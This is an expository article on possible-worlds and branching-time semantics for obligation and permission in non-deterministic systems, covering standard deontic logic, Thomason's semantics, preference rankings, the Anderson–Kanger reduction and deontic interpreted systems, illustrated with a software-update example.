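# Possible-worlds semantics for obligations in non-deterministic systems

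## Possible worlds, branching futures and the logic of "ought"

Possible-worlds semantics for obligations in non-deterministic systems is a family of methods for stating exactly when a sentence such as "the system must notify its operator" is true. A system is non-deterministic if it can continue in more than one way from the same state, as can a program waiting for a user's input, a network that may lose a message, or a person with a decision to make. Logicians define "must" and "may" by considering many complete ways things could be, called possible worlds, and asking in which of them a sentence holds. When the worlds are the alternative futures of one system, they form a tree, and claims about duty are interpreted as claims about that tree.

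The subject combines deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, with the logic of branching time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), deontic logic became a full branch of symbolic logic with Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951. The same encyclopedia's *Branching Time* (2025) traces the logic of branching time to a letter of September 1958 from a very young Saul Kripke to the logician Arthur Prior, who developed the idea during the 1960s. Computer scientists took up temporal logic after Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a language for describing and verifying what programs do.

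### Worlds and accessibility

Both lines of work use Kripke models. A Kripke model has three parts:

- W, a non-empty set of possible worlds;
- R, an accessibility relation between worlds, where wRv means that world v counts when someone evaluates a "must" or a "may" at world w;
- V, a valuation, which assigns to each basic sentence the set of worlds at which it is true.

Inside each world, "not" (¬), "and" and "if … then" (→) behave as in ordinary logic. "Necessarily p", written □p, is true at a world w if and only if p is true at every world accessible from w. "Possibly p", written ◇p, is true at w if and only if p is true at some world accessible from w. Each operator can be defined using the other, since ◇p is equivalent to ¬□¬p.

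A model with three worlds shows how the clauses work. Let u and v be the only worlds accessible from w, and let no world be accessible from u or v. Let p be true at u and v but false at w, and let q be true only at u. Then □p and ◇q are true at w, and □q is false there. □p is true at w even though p is false there, because w is not accessible from itself. At u, □p and □¬p are both true, because no world is accessible from u and so there is no counterexample to either.

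The modeller chooses what R means. If the "worlds" are instants and R is the relation of earlier to later, □p means that p will always be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) introduces Prior's tense operators this way. For obligation, R must relate each world to those in which things go as they should.

### Why obligation is not plain necessity

Medieval logicians noticed that obligation behaves much like necessity. Just as a thing is possible when its opposite is not necessary, it is permissible when its opposite is not obligatory. This is weak permission, which requires only that there be no obligation to the contrary, not that anyone has granted it.

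Obligation differs from necessity in that what is obligatory may be false, since people and machines neglect their obligations, whereas whatever is necessary is true. In a Kripke model, the step from □p to p is valid when R is reflexive, meaning that every world is accessible from itself. If p is true at all worlds accessible from w, and w is one of them, then p is true at w. For obligation, reflexivity would mean assuming that nobody ever does wrong. Deontic logicians therefore drop it and let R relate each world to the worlds that are acceptable relative to it. The textbook *Logic 2* describes these as ideal worlds, in which everything that happens conforms to the norms. Something is obligatory if it happens in all of them and permissible if it happens in at least one.

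Standard deontic logic, or SDL, is the system that results. With O for "it is obligatory that", its axioms and rules are:

- every tautology of ordinary propositional logic;
- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq);
- D: Op → ¬O¬p;
- modus ponens: from p and p → q, infer q;
- necessitation: if p is a theorem, then so is Op.

Modal logicians call this system KD, after its two characteristic axioms. In the models, it corresponds to a single condition on R, called seriality, which requires that every world have at least one world that is acceptable from its standpoint.

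Axiom D rules out contradictory obligations, and its proof uses seriality. Suppose Op is true at w. Then p is true at every world acceptable from w, and by seriality there is at least one such world, v. If O¬p were also true at w, then ¬p would be true at v as well, which is impossible because p is true there. So Op and O¬p cannot both be true at w.

This assumption matters because without an acceptable world every sentence of the form Op is true, as at the dead-end world u above, so everything is obligatory and nothing is permissible. Yet duties often seem to conflict. *Logic 2* gives the example of someone who has promised their family to be home for dinner and their friends to join them at the pub, and adds that legal codes can contain contradictory rules. One answer is that O stands for what is obligatory all things considered, after the weightier duty has overridden the other. That works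 when one duty is weightier, but when neither is, giving up axiom D does not help much. Even in the weaker logic K, Op and O¬p together entail Oq for every q, so two incompatible promises would create a duty to commit murder. Representing an unresolved conflict therefore requires giving up SDL's interpretation of "obligatory", not just one of its axioms.

SDL also makes every logical consequence of an obligation obligatory. If p entails q, then p → q is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → q), and K then lets us derive Oq from Op. So if a system ought to notify its operator, it ought to notify its operator or delete the logs. Alf Ross raised this puzzle with the example of a letter that one ought to post, and hence ought to post or burn. The result is odd but less serious than it seems, because SDL does not let anyone infer from the disjunction that burning the letter is permissible. *Logic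 2* makes a related point about the theorem that every logical truth is obligatory, suggesting that "it ought to rain or not rain" may sound wrong only because it is never useful to say.

Deontic logic can use a single set of norms to divide all worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones or, more commonly, let the norms vary from world to world. *Logic 2* gives the example of a world whose traffic laws require cyclists to wear top hats. A bareheaded cyclist there breaks that world's laws but none of ours. The two conceptions differ only on sentences with one "ought" inside another, such as "it ought to be the case that encryption is obligatory", which concern what the rules themselves should be.

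Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently recovered the theorems of SDL by defining obligation as what is necessary if all demands are to be met. Roderick Chisholm's well-known puzzle of 1963 showed that SDL cannot represent duties that arise from the breach of other duties. Another gap motivates the use of branching time. Someone who walks past a drowning baby ought to rescue it, but in many faultless worlds no baby fell into the pond. If "obligatory" meant "true in all faultless worlds", there would be no duty to rescue. The worlds that count must share the circumstances of the case, especially whatever can no longer be changed. SDL cannot pick out those worlds, because its worlds have no past or future.

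### From transition systems to trees

Engineers usually begin with a transition system, which consists of a set of states, arrows that show which state can follow which, and labels that record what is true in each state. For example, a system with an update to install can deploy it at once or test it first, and the update then proves sound or faulty. If the system tested a faulty update, it withdraws the update. If it deployed a faulty update, there is an outage, and at the next step the system either notifies its operator or stays silent. This transition system has seven states, with four arrows leaving the starting state and two leaving the outage.

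The other five states are endpoints. Giving each an arrow back to itself is convenient because every state then has a successor and every run is infinite. *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (Emerson and Halpern, 1986) does the same, treating a finite run of a program as an infinite one that repeats its last state forever.

To unfold a transition system into a tree, start at the initial state, draw a separate branch for each arrow, and do the same again wherever a branch arrives. The points of the tree are moments. A complete branch is a history, and it takes the place of a possible world. The update system has five histories:

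- h1: deploy, sound;
- h2: deploy, faulty, outage, notify;
- h3: deploy, faulty, outage, stay silent;
- h4: test, sound;
- h5: test, faulty, withdraw.

All five histories pass through the first moment, m0, but only h2 and h3 pass through m1, the moment of the outage.

Unlike a moment, a state can recur. If the system withdrew an update and returned to its starting state, the moment would still be new, because it would have a withdrawal in its past. In the formal definition of a tree, the relation of earlier to later is irreflexive (no moment precedes itself) and transitive, so no moment can recur. For any two moments, there is a moment at or before both. The tree does not branch backward, so if two different moments both precede a third, one of the two precedes the other. Each moment therefore has exactly one past but can have several futures. A history is a set of moments in a single line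 to which no other moment could be added without breaking the line.

A sentence in a tree is true or false relative to a moment and a history that runs through it. "There will be an outage" is true at m0 on h2 and false at m0 on h1. A sentence is settled, or historically necessary, at a moment if it is true there on every history that runs through that moment. At m0 it is not settled whether there will be an outage. At m1 the outage is settled. Everything that lies wholly in the past or present is also settled, so the range of possibilities shrinks as time passes. Prior thought that philosophers should routinely ask "When was it possible?" when told that something was possible.

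Prior preferred another reading of "will", which he associated with C. S. Peirce. On that reading, an event will happen only if it happens on every open history, so "there will be an outage" and "there will never be an outage" are both false at m0. The version with two coordinates, named after William of Ockham, has been much more influential. It distinguishes "will" from "will inevitably", which is a clear advantage for studying duty, because a system can have a duty to notify its operator even when it is not settled that it will do so.

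In the example, we stipulate that whether the update proves sound depends on conditions that arise only after m0 and that the system's choice does not affect. This is needed because Belnap, Perloff and Xu, in their standard 2001 book on the logic of agency, insist that the branches of a tree stand for objective possibilities, as opposed to what might be true for all anyone knows. If the outcome depended only on whether the code already contained a fault, the future would, strictly speaking, be unknown but not open.

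### Non-determinism and probability

Two arrows out of a state in a transition system mean that either successor can come next. They don't give probabilities, so they don't imply that each successor has a chance of one half. They also don't show who or what decides between the successors. The update system itself chooses between "deploy" and "test" but does not choose between "sound" and "faulty", yet a bare transition system uses the same kind of arrow for both.

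A Markov decision process (MDP) separates probabilistic from non-deterministic choice. It lists the actions available in each state and gives each action a probability distribution over the next states. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, explain this with a children's board game. Players throw a six-sided die. Four faces each name a fruit to pick, a fifth moves a raven towards the orchard, and the sixth lets the player take any fruit that is left. The throw is probabilistic because each face has a one-in-six chance, while the free pick is non-deterministic because the rules don't assign probabilities to the player's options.

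A policy is a rule that selects an action based on everything that has happened so far. Fixing a policy removes the non-determinism and turns the model into a Markov chain, in which every event has a definite probability. Until then, each event has only a range of probabilities. Suppose the update is faulty with probability q. A system that deploys has an outage with probability q, and a system that tests first has none, so the probability of an outage has a maximum of q and a minimum of 0. Verification usually works with such extremes. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes how, in computer security, non-determinism represents what an adversary might do and probability represents randomness such as key generation. Nobody can sensibly assign a probability to the adversary's next move, so the analyst considers what happens under the worst one.

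### The temporal logics

Rules for systems often concern order and timing, and "obligatory" and "settled" alone cannot express those. Temporal logic adds operators that apply to a path, which is the computer scientist's word for a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on along one history:

- Xp, "next p", is true if p is true at s₁;
- Gp, "always p", is true if p is true at every state of the path;
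- Fp, "eventually p", is true if p is true at some state of the path;
- p U q, "p until q", is true if q is true at some state and p is true at every state before it.

Computer scientists count the present state s₀ as part of the future in the semantics of G, F and U, while philosophers mostly do not. Under the computer scientists' convention, "there is never an outage" is G¬outage, and "whenever there is an outage, the system notifies its operator at the next step" is G(outage → X notify). The second formula is true on h2 and false on h3. It is trivially true on the other three histories because no outage occurs on them.

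Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL), which combines these operators with the ordinary connectives. Each formula describes a single path, and a system satisfies the formula when all its paths do. The logic CTL* adds path quantifiers, with A for "on every path from here" and E for "on some path from here". *The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics* (2020) defines CTL* as LTL plus the quantifier E over a tree. At m0 in the example, EF outage is true, but AF outage and AG¬outage are false. A corresponds to the philosopher's "it is settled that", and E to "it is still possible that".

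Researchers once disagreed about whether the quantifiers were needed. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport had argued that linear time is better for reasoning about concurrent programs, whose parts run side by side. Emerson and Halpern replied that his comparison applied only to two particular logics, not to linear and branching time in general. They granted that linear logic is generally adequate for verifying an existing program, since the verifier wants properties that hold on every path and can reason about an arbitrary one. But a designer may also want to require that alternatives stay open. For example, AG EF safe means that from every state the system can reach, some path leads to a safe state. No LTL formula expresses this, because the requirement concerns paths that branch off from the one the system actually takes. The same point applies to permission, since a system that is permitted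 to do either of two things needs a path for each.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces A and E with probabilities, as *A Probabilistic Model-Checking Framework for Cognitive Assessment and Training* (2026) summarises it. The formula P≥0.99[G¬outage] means that the probability of a path without an outage is at least 0.99. In an MDP that probability depends on the policy, and Volk and colleagues note that the standard queries check whether a bound holds for every policy or for some policy. Even a probability of 1 is a weaker requirement than A. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, heads eventually comes up with probability 1, but "on every path, eventually heads" is false because on one path every toss lands tails.

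None of these operators means "ought". That AG¬outage is false at m0 shows that the system can cause an outage, but not that it is permitted to. The tree and the temporal operators specify what can happen and what a rule requires on each history. They do not supply the relation that selects the acceptable histories, which SDL took for granted.

### The running example

To ask what the update system ought to do, we also need a number for each history and two rules. The number measures how good the outcome is overall. It is highest when an immediate deployment goes well, and testing lowers it by causing delay. The rules require the system to cause no outage and, if there is an outage, to notify the operator at the next step.

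| History | Choice at m0 | Update | What follows | Value | "Cause no outage" | "If there is an outage, notify" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | deploy | sound | update runs | 10 | kept | kept (no outage) |
| h2 | deploy | faulty | outage, then notice to the operator | 1 | broken | kept |
| h3 | deploy | faulty | outage, then silence | 0 | broken | broken |
| h4 | test | sound | update runs after a delay | 6 | kept | kept (no outage) |
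| h5 | test | faulty | system withdraws the update | 5 | kept | kept (no outage) |

The values and the rules are separate pieces of information. Both put h2 and h3 at the bottom, but only the values distinguish between h1, h4 and h5. The table gives no probability for a faulty update.

Must the system test at m0? Deploying can lead to h1, the best history, which breaks no rule, but it can also lead to the worst history. Testing rules out both. If the system is permitted to deploy, it is unclear whether the existence of h1 is enough to justify that permission or whether there must also be some assurance that h1 will happen.

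At m1 the outage has occurred, and both remaining histories break the first rule. If an acceptable history is one that breaks no rule, then none is left, and the assumption of seriality fails exactly when the operator most needs to hear from the system. This leaves open whether the system must still notify the operator, and on what basis.

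## Obligation as what holds in the best futures still open

The most direct way to give a tree the acceptable worlds that SDL needs is to count some of the histories through each moment as acceptable and to call obligatory whatever holds on all the acceptable ones. The philosopher Richmond Thomason presented this idea in a talk in December 1970 and published it a decade later in *Deontic Logic as Founded on Tense Logic* (Thomason 1981), which argued that a logic of obligation presupposes a logic of tense. Earlier writers had discussed time but did not base their logics on it. Popławski (2023), in *Aspekty temporalne powinności w logice deontycznej*, traces their discussion from 1951 onwards and finds that it was mostly about when an obligation is in force.

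### Thomason's semantics

A model adds to the tree a relation S between moments and histories, where mSh means that h is an acceptable way for things to go on from m. Every history acceptable at m must run through m, and every moment must have at least one acceptable history. OA is true at m on h if and only if A is true at m on every history g such that mSg. This condition does not depend on h, so what a system ought to do at m is the same whichever history turns out to be actual.

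Thomason restricts S to open histories because "ought" must be useful to someone deciding what to do. Suppose that at 3:00 you promise to fetch a can of dog food by 4:00, and by 3:45 you have spent the money on bubble gum and comic books. You can no longer follow the advice "You ought to get the dog food" without stealing it, but "You ought to say you won't be bringing it" is good advice. If both were true in the same sense, SDL would combine them into a duty to get the dog food and also to say you won't. Once no open history includes an honest purchase by 4:00, the first duty lapses, leaving only the second.

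The relation can also select new histories as time passes, which is how obligations begin. In another of Thomason's examples, George is free on Monday to accept or refuse a request to drive people to a picnic on Saturday. At that point, only some acceptable histories include the drive. If he then promises to do it, every history that is acceptable after the promise includes the drive.

### What "ought" implies

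At least one history is acceptable and all acceptable histories are open, so OA entails ◇A, meaning that whatever ought to be so is so on some open history. This is one of several principles called "ought implies can". *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) calls it "ought implies actually possible". A weaker principle, equivalent to SDL's axiom D, requires only that obligations be consistent. A stronger one requires that the agent be able to see to it that the obligation is met.

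The stronger principle does not hold in Thomason's semantics. If I ought to pay you $50 tomorrow, then I pay you on every acceptable history, so a heart attack does not stop me first on any of them. It follows that I ought not to have a heart attack. Thomason accepts this, remarking that "oughts are risky", and holds that it is odd to say for some reason other than being false.

A consequence that is harder to accept is that □A, read here as "it is settled that A", entails OA, because whatever is settled holds on every acceptable history. At m1, the moment of the outage in the running example, there therefore ought to be an outage. DeCew (1978), in *The Problem of Conditional Obligation*, objected that for any sentence A without a future operator, OA is true exactly when A is. "I ought to pay" must therefore mean that I ought to pay at some later time. This reading does not help with "I ought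 to pay you on Saturday at 3:00" if the payment is expressed by a basic sentence whose truth depends on the moment alone. The obligation would then be true only if I was in fact going to pay. The remedy is to let the truth of dated sentences depend on the history as well, as the truth of "there will be an outage" does.

### How obligations lapse

Thomason's companion chapter, *Deontic Logic and the Role of Freedom in Moral Deliberation*, uses an example to show how obligations change over time. You borrow a colleague's notes, promise to return them before a 2:00 lecture, and take them home, half an hour away. Until 1:30, you ought to return them by 2:00. After 1:30, the notes are not back in time in any history still open, so other duties replace the first, perhaps to phone a warning or to take the notes straight to the lecture hall. If you ignore those duties, they lapse too.

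Ordinary speech follows the same pattern. *What should have been the case* (Marra 2013) gives the example of an office that takes calls until 5 pm. At 7 pm, it is odd to tell someone "you should call the office by 5 pm" but natural to say "you should have called".

Thomason has a second, judgmental "ought" to express that something is still wrong after the deadline. We evaluate it from the standpoint of an earlier moment, replacing the present moment with those that ought, from that standpoint, to have come about instead. OA is true if A holds on the acceptable histories through each of these moments. For the outage, we go back to m0, follow the histories that were acceptable there, and stop at the time of m1. If none of them contains an outage, there ought not to be one now. This "ought" implies that A was possible at the earlier moment, but not that it still is.

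One worry about the deliberative "ought" is that people could escape a duty by making it impossible, or by believing it to be so. Thomason describes someone afraid of flying who has agreed to attend a meeting that can be reached only by air. Expecting to lose his courage at the airport, he treats his absence as settled, concludes that the organisers ought to have early notice, and writes to excuse himself. He is mistaken about which histories are open, because he can board the aeroplane, however unlikely he is to do so. Thomason's principle is that people who are deliberating should not treat their own probable failures as fixed, though they should allow for other people's, as a parent does on learning that the babysitter is unreliable. Thomason concedes that this sets a heroic standard. Applying it also requires information about whose choice, if anyone's, separates one history from another,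 which S does not record.

### Ranking the histories

S also does not explain what makes a history acceptable. Ranking histories handles cases that a fixed set of acceptable ones, with closed histories deleted, cannot. In Thomason's example, two winter backpackers are a day's walk from help when one breaks a leg. The other should leave at once if help can arrive in time, and stay otherwise. When rescue is impossible, deleting the histories with a rescue from a fixed set of ideal ones leaves none, whereas a ranking still includes a next-best history.

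Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, works out the logic of such rankings for worlds in general. A ranking is standard if it meets three conditions:

- it is reflexive: every world is at least as good as itself;
- it is transitive: if b is at least as good as c, and c as d, then b is at least as good as d;
- it is connected: of any two worlds, one is at least as good as the other.

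OA is true if A is true at some world and at every world at least as good as it. When there are best worlds, this means that A is true at all of them. Goble proves that the sentences valid on all standard rankings are exactly the theorems of SDL.

The clause refers to a threshold because there may be no best world. Imagine a system whose outcome is worth n if it stops at step n, and worth nothing if it never stops. Every history on which it stops is worse than one on which it stops later. Goble's clause implies that the system ought to stop at some time and that, for each n, it ought not to stop before step n. Any finite number of these obligations can be met together, but not all of them. The limit assumption excludes rankings like this one, in which worlds get better without end. Goble shows that this assumption adds no theorems to SDL. The much stronger assumption that every ranking has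 at most two tiers adds none either. The top tier is then SDL's set of acceptable worlds, so SDL can be seen as the theory of a ranking that ignores all differences among the worlds below the top.

Connectedness makes a difference when a person has promised the same evening to family and to friends, and neither promise outweighs the other. If a world where only the first promise is kept and a world where only the second is kept are incomparable, and no other world is as good as either, Goble's clause makes each promise obligatory. There is no world where both are kept, so there is no obligation to keep both, and no duty to commit murder follows. The inference from OA and OB to O(A and B) therefore fails.

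Ranking worlds in this way does not solve Ross's puzzle about the letter. *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* argues that avoiding the paradoxes requires no longer treating "obligatory" as "true in every world of a chosen set". It proposes starting from permission instead, on the principle that anything better than something permitted is also permitted.

### What the update system ought to do

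In the update example, the single best history at m0 is h1, where the system deploys the update and it proves sound, with a value of 10. The system therefore ought to deploy and is forbidden to test. By the same reasoning, the update ought to prove sound, although the system does not control whether it does. The obligation to deploy holds even though deploying can also lead to h3, the worst history. The objection that this view can make gambling a duty leads to the dominance ought of Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*.

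The answer changes if acceptable futures only have to be good enough, not the best. Rönnedal (2020), in *The Moral Law and The Good in Temporal Modal Deontic Logic*, takes the acceptable worlds at a time to be the best of those still historically accessible, and notes that "good" can be read as "good enough". If a value of 5 is good enough, h1, h4 and h5 are all acceptable, and the system may either deploy or test.

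Ranking histories by how well they keep the rules also selects those three, since only they break no rule. An outage is forbidden, and neither action is required. Deploying is permitted only because of h1, however unlikely h1 is.

At m1, where no open history keeps both rules, the details of the ranking matter, although they made no difference at m0.

| What counts as best | Best at m0 | Verdict at m0 | Best at m1 | Verdict at m1 |
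|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest value | h1 | must deploy | h2 | must notify |
| a fixed set: histories that break no rule | h1, h4, h5 | no outage; may deploy or test | none | everything obligatory, vacuously |
| two tiers: breaks no rule, or breaks some | h1, h4, h5 | no outage; may deploy or test | h2, h3 | may notify or stay silent |
| fewest rules broken | h1, h4, h5 | no outage; may deploy or test | h2 | must notify |

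The two-tier ranking has all the detail that SDL can use, yet it permits silence after an outage. To make notifying obligatory, the ranking must distinguish between bad histories. Counting violations does this, but it gives every rule equal weight. One could instead rank a history above another only when the rules it breaks are a proper subset of those the other breaks. This also puts h2 above h3. In a larger system, however, two histories would be incomparable whenever each breaks a rule the other doesn't, and connectedness would fail.

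### Conditional obligation

The lower tiers also matter at m0, because a designer wants to say in advance what the system must do if there is an outage. The two obvious formulas for this, O(A → B) and A → OB, both fail. As DeCew explains, O(A → B) follows from O¬A, so a forbidden act would commit the agent to anything, and A → OB is true whenever A is false. Both formulas also still hold when any further condition is added to A. But if Smith has borrowed $50 from Jones, Smith ought to repay it, unless Jones has forgiven the loan.

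Marra describes a two-place operator that Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969. O(B/A), read as "if A, it is obligatory that B", is true when B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. For example, Smith might repay in all the best worlds where Smith borrows from Jones, but not in all the best worlds where Jones also forgives the loan.

In the example, O(notify/outage) is true at m0 whether histories are ranked by value or by the number of rules broken, since h2 is the best history with an outage under both rankings. The histories with an outage are exactly those that run through m1, so imposing the condition at m0 gives the same result as waiting until m1, provided the ranking has not changed. Other conditions concern things the system cannot know in time, such as whether an update is sound. Ranked by value, the best history with a sound update is h1, so the system ought to deploy if the update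 will prove sound. The best history with a faulty update is h5, so the system ought to test if the update will prove faulty. The question of detachment, which is whether someone may drop the condition when it is true or only when it is itself obligatory, belongs with duties after a violation.

Thomason wanted to account for conditional obligation without a special operator, by combining a theory of "if" with a separate theory of "ought". By 1980 Thomason thought the argument for this approach was overstated, because it did not show that English has no special connective for "if … ought".

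Conditional obligations also depend more on the limit assumption than plain ones do. DeCew reports an objection that Alan McMichael raised against David Lewis's similar theory. If some good, such as happiness, can exist in any amount, then for any world where Jesse robs a bank, confesses and returns the loot, there is a better world where Jesse robs the bank and keeps quiet, with enough extra happiness elsewhere to make up for it. So it is never true that, having robbed the bank, Jesse ought to confess. Lewis replied that a strange ethical doctrine was bound to give strange results. DeCew answered that many kinds of utilitarians accept such a good, including those who value knowledge or justice over pleasure. Restricting the worlds to open histories greatly weakens the objection. Rönnedal thinks it reasonable to suppose that the options still accessible to someone making a practical decision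 contain no endless series of better and better worlds.

### Actions that start and stop obligations

A fixed ranking determines how obligations change as histories close, but George's promise changes which histories are acceptable, and the modeller has to supply that change by hand. In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) try to derive it from the actions. The situation calculus is a logical language for describing how actions change the world. A situation is a finite sequence of actions from an initial situation S₀, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in s, so situations form a tree. A fluent is a fact that can vary between situations, such as whether a door is locked. For each fluent, an axiom states which actions make it true, which make it false, and that no other action changes it.

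Kalala and colleagues treat deontic accessibility as another fluent. O(s′, s) means that s′ is accessible from s, and they define obligation from it as standard deontic logic does. In their example, unlocking a door creates an obligation that it be locked. Locking it ends that obligation and creates another, that the manager be notified, which ends with the notification. After an action with no bearing on obligations, such as walking to the door, the accessible situations are those that result from doing the same action in the situations accessible before. Robert Demolombe and Andreas Herzig had earlier ranked situations by how ideal they were, but Kalala and colleagues use no such ranking.

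Their correctness theorem has three parts:

- creation: after an action that produces an obligation of F, F is obligatory;
- stoppage: if F is obligatory and an action makes F true, F is no longer obligatory afterwards;
- persistence: if F is obligatory and an action does not make F true, F remains obligatory.

The paper proves only stoppage and omits the other two proofs, including the one for persistence. The proof of stoppage also has a gap, because it assumes without argument that some situation is accessible after the obligation ends. The construction keeps only alternatives in which F is false, but notifying the manager makes "notified" true in the alternatives too. That seems to leave no accessible alternatives, in which case everything would be obligatory.

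The intended behaviour is nearly the reverse of Thomason's. For Thomason, a duty lapses when it is too late to fulfil it, and whatever is already settled is trivially obligatory. Here, a duty lasts until someone fulfils it, however late. This suits a debt or an overdue notice, but not a standing duty to keep a door locked, which would end as soon as the door was locked.

The paper also extends regression, a method that turns a question about a later situation into one about S₀ by working backwards through the actions. The authors have in mind smart contracts, which are programs that carry out the terms of an agreement. Regression would let a computer work out which obligations hold after a given series of steps. The authors leave violations, and the duties that violations trigger, to future work. Their formalism could represent an outage as an action that produces a duty to notify, but it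 cannot yet record that the outage itself broke a rule.

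## Obligation as staying clear of marked violations

A formalism that records breaches needs a violation marker, a proposition that is true exactly where someone or something has broken a rule. A model with such a marker does not need a separate relation to pick out the acceptable histories, which are the open histories on which the marker stays false. Ordinary necessity can then express "ought".

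### The Anderson–Kanger reduction

Kanger used a constant d, read as "all normative demands are met". Anderson used its negation s, at first read as "there is a liability to sanction". Their definitions of obligation are equivalent:

- Kanger: OA is short for □(d → A);
- Anderson: OA is short for □(¬A → s).

Kanger defines A as obligatory if, necessarily, A is true whenever all demands are met. Anderson defines it as obligatory if failing to bring A about necessarily involves a violation. The logic is the basic modal logic K with one extra axiom, ◇d, where d stands for "all demands are met", so the axiom means that the demands can all be met. In each model, d is true at a fixed set of worlds, and every world must have access to at least one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this condition strong seriality. An SDL sentence is a theorem of SDL exactly when its translation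 is a theorem of this logic.

Because obligation and necessity are now expressed in the same language, some principles that connect them become provable. Two of these, OA → ◇A and □A → OA, already hold in Thomason's semantics. The second has the awkward consequence, in both Thomason's semantics and the reduction, that whatever is settled is obligatory.

If we also assume that whatever is necessary is true, we can prove O(OA → A), the principle that obligations ought to be met. If OA is true at an accessible world where d is true, then □(d → A) is true there, so d → A is true there, and therefore A is too. This principle is not a theorem of SDL. On a tree the extra assumption always holds, because the actual history is always among the open ones, so reading □ as "it is settled that" gives a logic slightly stronger than SDL.

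In the running example, let d mean that the history as a whole breaks neither rule. At m0, d is true on h1, h4 and h5, so the verdicts match those from a fixed set of histories that break no rule.

It is doubtful whether the reduction explains what obligation is. "All demands are met" seems to mean that all obligations have been fulfilled, which makes the definition circular. Reading d as "circumstances are ideal" avoids the circle but may make obligation too demanding, since ideal circumstances could include generosity beyond the call of duty. Anderson's liability to sanction is more promising, but it is circular too if being liable to punishment just means that punishment is permissible. It also implies that duties nobody enforces, such as keeping a small promise to a friend, carry a penalty. These problems don't affect the proofs, and they matter less to engineers, who usually have a specification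 and can use it to decide where d is true.

### Two readings of "may"

Under the reduction, "A is permitted" becomes ◇(d ∧ A), meaning that A is compatible with meeting every demand. Deploying is permitted in this sense at m0 because the system deploys and meets every demand on h1. But an operator who asks whether the system may deploy might want to know whether deploying guarantees that no rule is broken. The formula for that is □(A → d), which reverses the conditional in the definition of obligation.

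| Choice at m0 | Can be done without violation: ◇(d ∧ A) | Guarantees compliance: □(A → d) | Obligatory: □(d → A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| deploy | yes, on h1 | no, because of h2 and h3 | no, because of h4 and h5 |
| test | yes, on h4 and h5 | yes | no, because of h1 |

The system may test in both senses but may deploy only in the first.

In *Deontic Action Logics for Specification and Analysis of Fault-Tolerance*, Castro (2009) builds both readings into a logic for software that must keep working when faults occur. Castro interprets an action as the set of events it can be part of, since other agents or the environment may act at the same time. An action is weakly permitted if at least one of these events is allowed and strongly permitted if all of them are. At m0, "deploy" covers two events, deploying a sound update and deploying a faulty one, and only the first is allowed. "Deploy" is therefore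 weakly permitted, which agrees with SDL.

Strong permission to do a or b means that each is strongly permitted, whereas weak permission to do a or b requires only that one of them be weakly permitted. Castro defines an action as obligatory if it is strongly permitted and doing anything else is not even weakly permitted. This blocks Ross's inference from a duty to post the letter to a duty to post or burn it, because the second duty would require burning it to be permitted.

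An oddity of strong permission is that impossible actions are strongly permitted, since there is no forbidden way of doing them. Castro's logic also lacks the principle that "ought" implies "can". Whether an event is allowed does not depend on whether it can occur, so a cash machine that has paid out money can be obliged to print a receipt even when it has run out of paper. Castro regards this as correct for computing systems. The Anderson–Kanger definition rules it out because it requires every obligation to be met at some accessible world.

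### Correct and incorrect states

An engineer still needs a way to say where the demands are met in a system with several parts. Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, construct a model for this in four steps:

1. Give each agent a set of local states, each of which contains all the information the agent has at a given instant. Give the environment a set of states too.
2. Form global states, each consisting of one local state for every agent and one state of the environment.
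3. Divide each agent's local states into green ones, which its specification allows, and red ones, which it does not. Every agent must have at least one green state.
4. Count OᵢA as true at a global state if A is true at every global state in which agent i's local state is green.

OᵢA means that A is the case whenever agent i is working correctly. The paper warns against reading it as "it is obligatory for agent i that A". It also shows that the operator fits Anderson's pattern, with one constant per agent, because OᵢA is equivalent to □(gᵢ → A), where gᵢ means that agent i is in a green state and □ ranges over all global states. The system as a whole can then be defined as correct when every agent is in a green state, which suits safety-critical systems, or when at least one is, which suits systems with redundant parts.

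The set of green states is the same at every global state, so if OᵢA is true at one global state, it is true at all of them. If the outage is a red state for the update system, "no outage" holds wherever the system is working correctly, so it is obligatory even during an outage. The operator never makes everything obligatory, but it doesn't help the system decide what to do next, because the language has no temporal operators and □ takes in global states that the system can no longer reach. The operator is thus closer to Thomason's judgmental "ought" than to his deliberative one.

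It is more useful for finding which guarantees depend on which component. Lomuscio and Sergot apply it to a standard problem in which a sender must send a receiver one bit over a channel that may lose messages. The sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver stays silent until the bit arrives and then sends acknowledgements forever. An agent "knows" A if A is true at every global state that contains the agent's current local state. If both sides follow the protocol, a sender that has received an acknowledgement knows that the receiver knows the bit.

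The example is then extended with red states in which the receiver has acknowledged a bit that never arrived. After an acknowledgement, the sender no longer knows that the receiver has the bit, because it may not have arrived. The sender still knows this on the assumption that the receiver is working correctly, which means ignoring the global states where the receiver's state is red. Another remedy is to add a controller that blocks false acknowledgements. The sender then regains this knowledge, but on the assumption that the controller works correctly. A fault in which the receiver gets the bit and fails to acknowledge it is less serious, since it cannot mislead the sender.

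### Rules as forbidden transitions

*Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) marks the arrows of a transition system, because a red state does not show which step was wrong or whose step it was. Each arrow belongs to the agent whose action causes it. A normative system is a set of forbidden arrows that leaves every state with at least one legal arrow. The designer's objective is a formula of CTL, the part of CTL* in which every temporal operator comes directly after A or E. The rules are effective if this formula is true at the initial state of the system that remains when the forbidden arrows are deleted.

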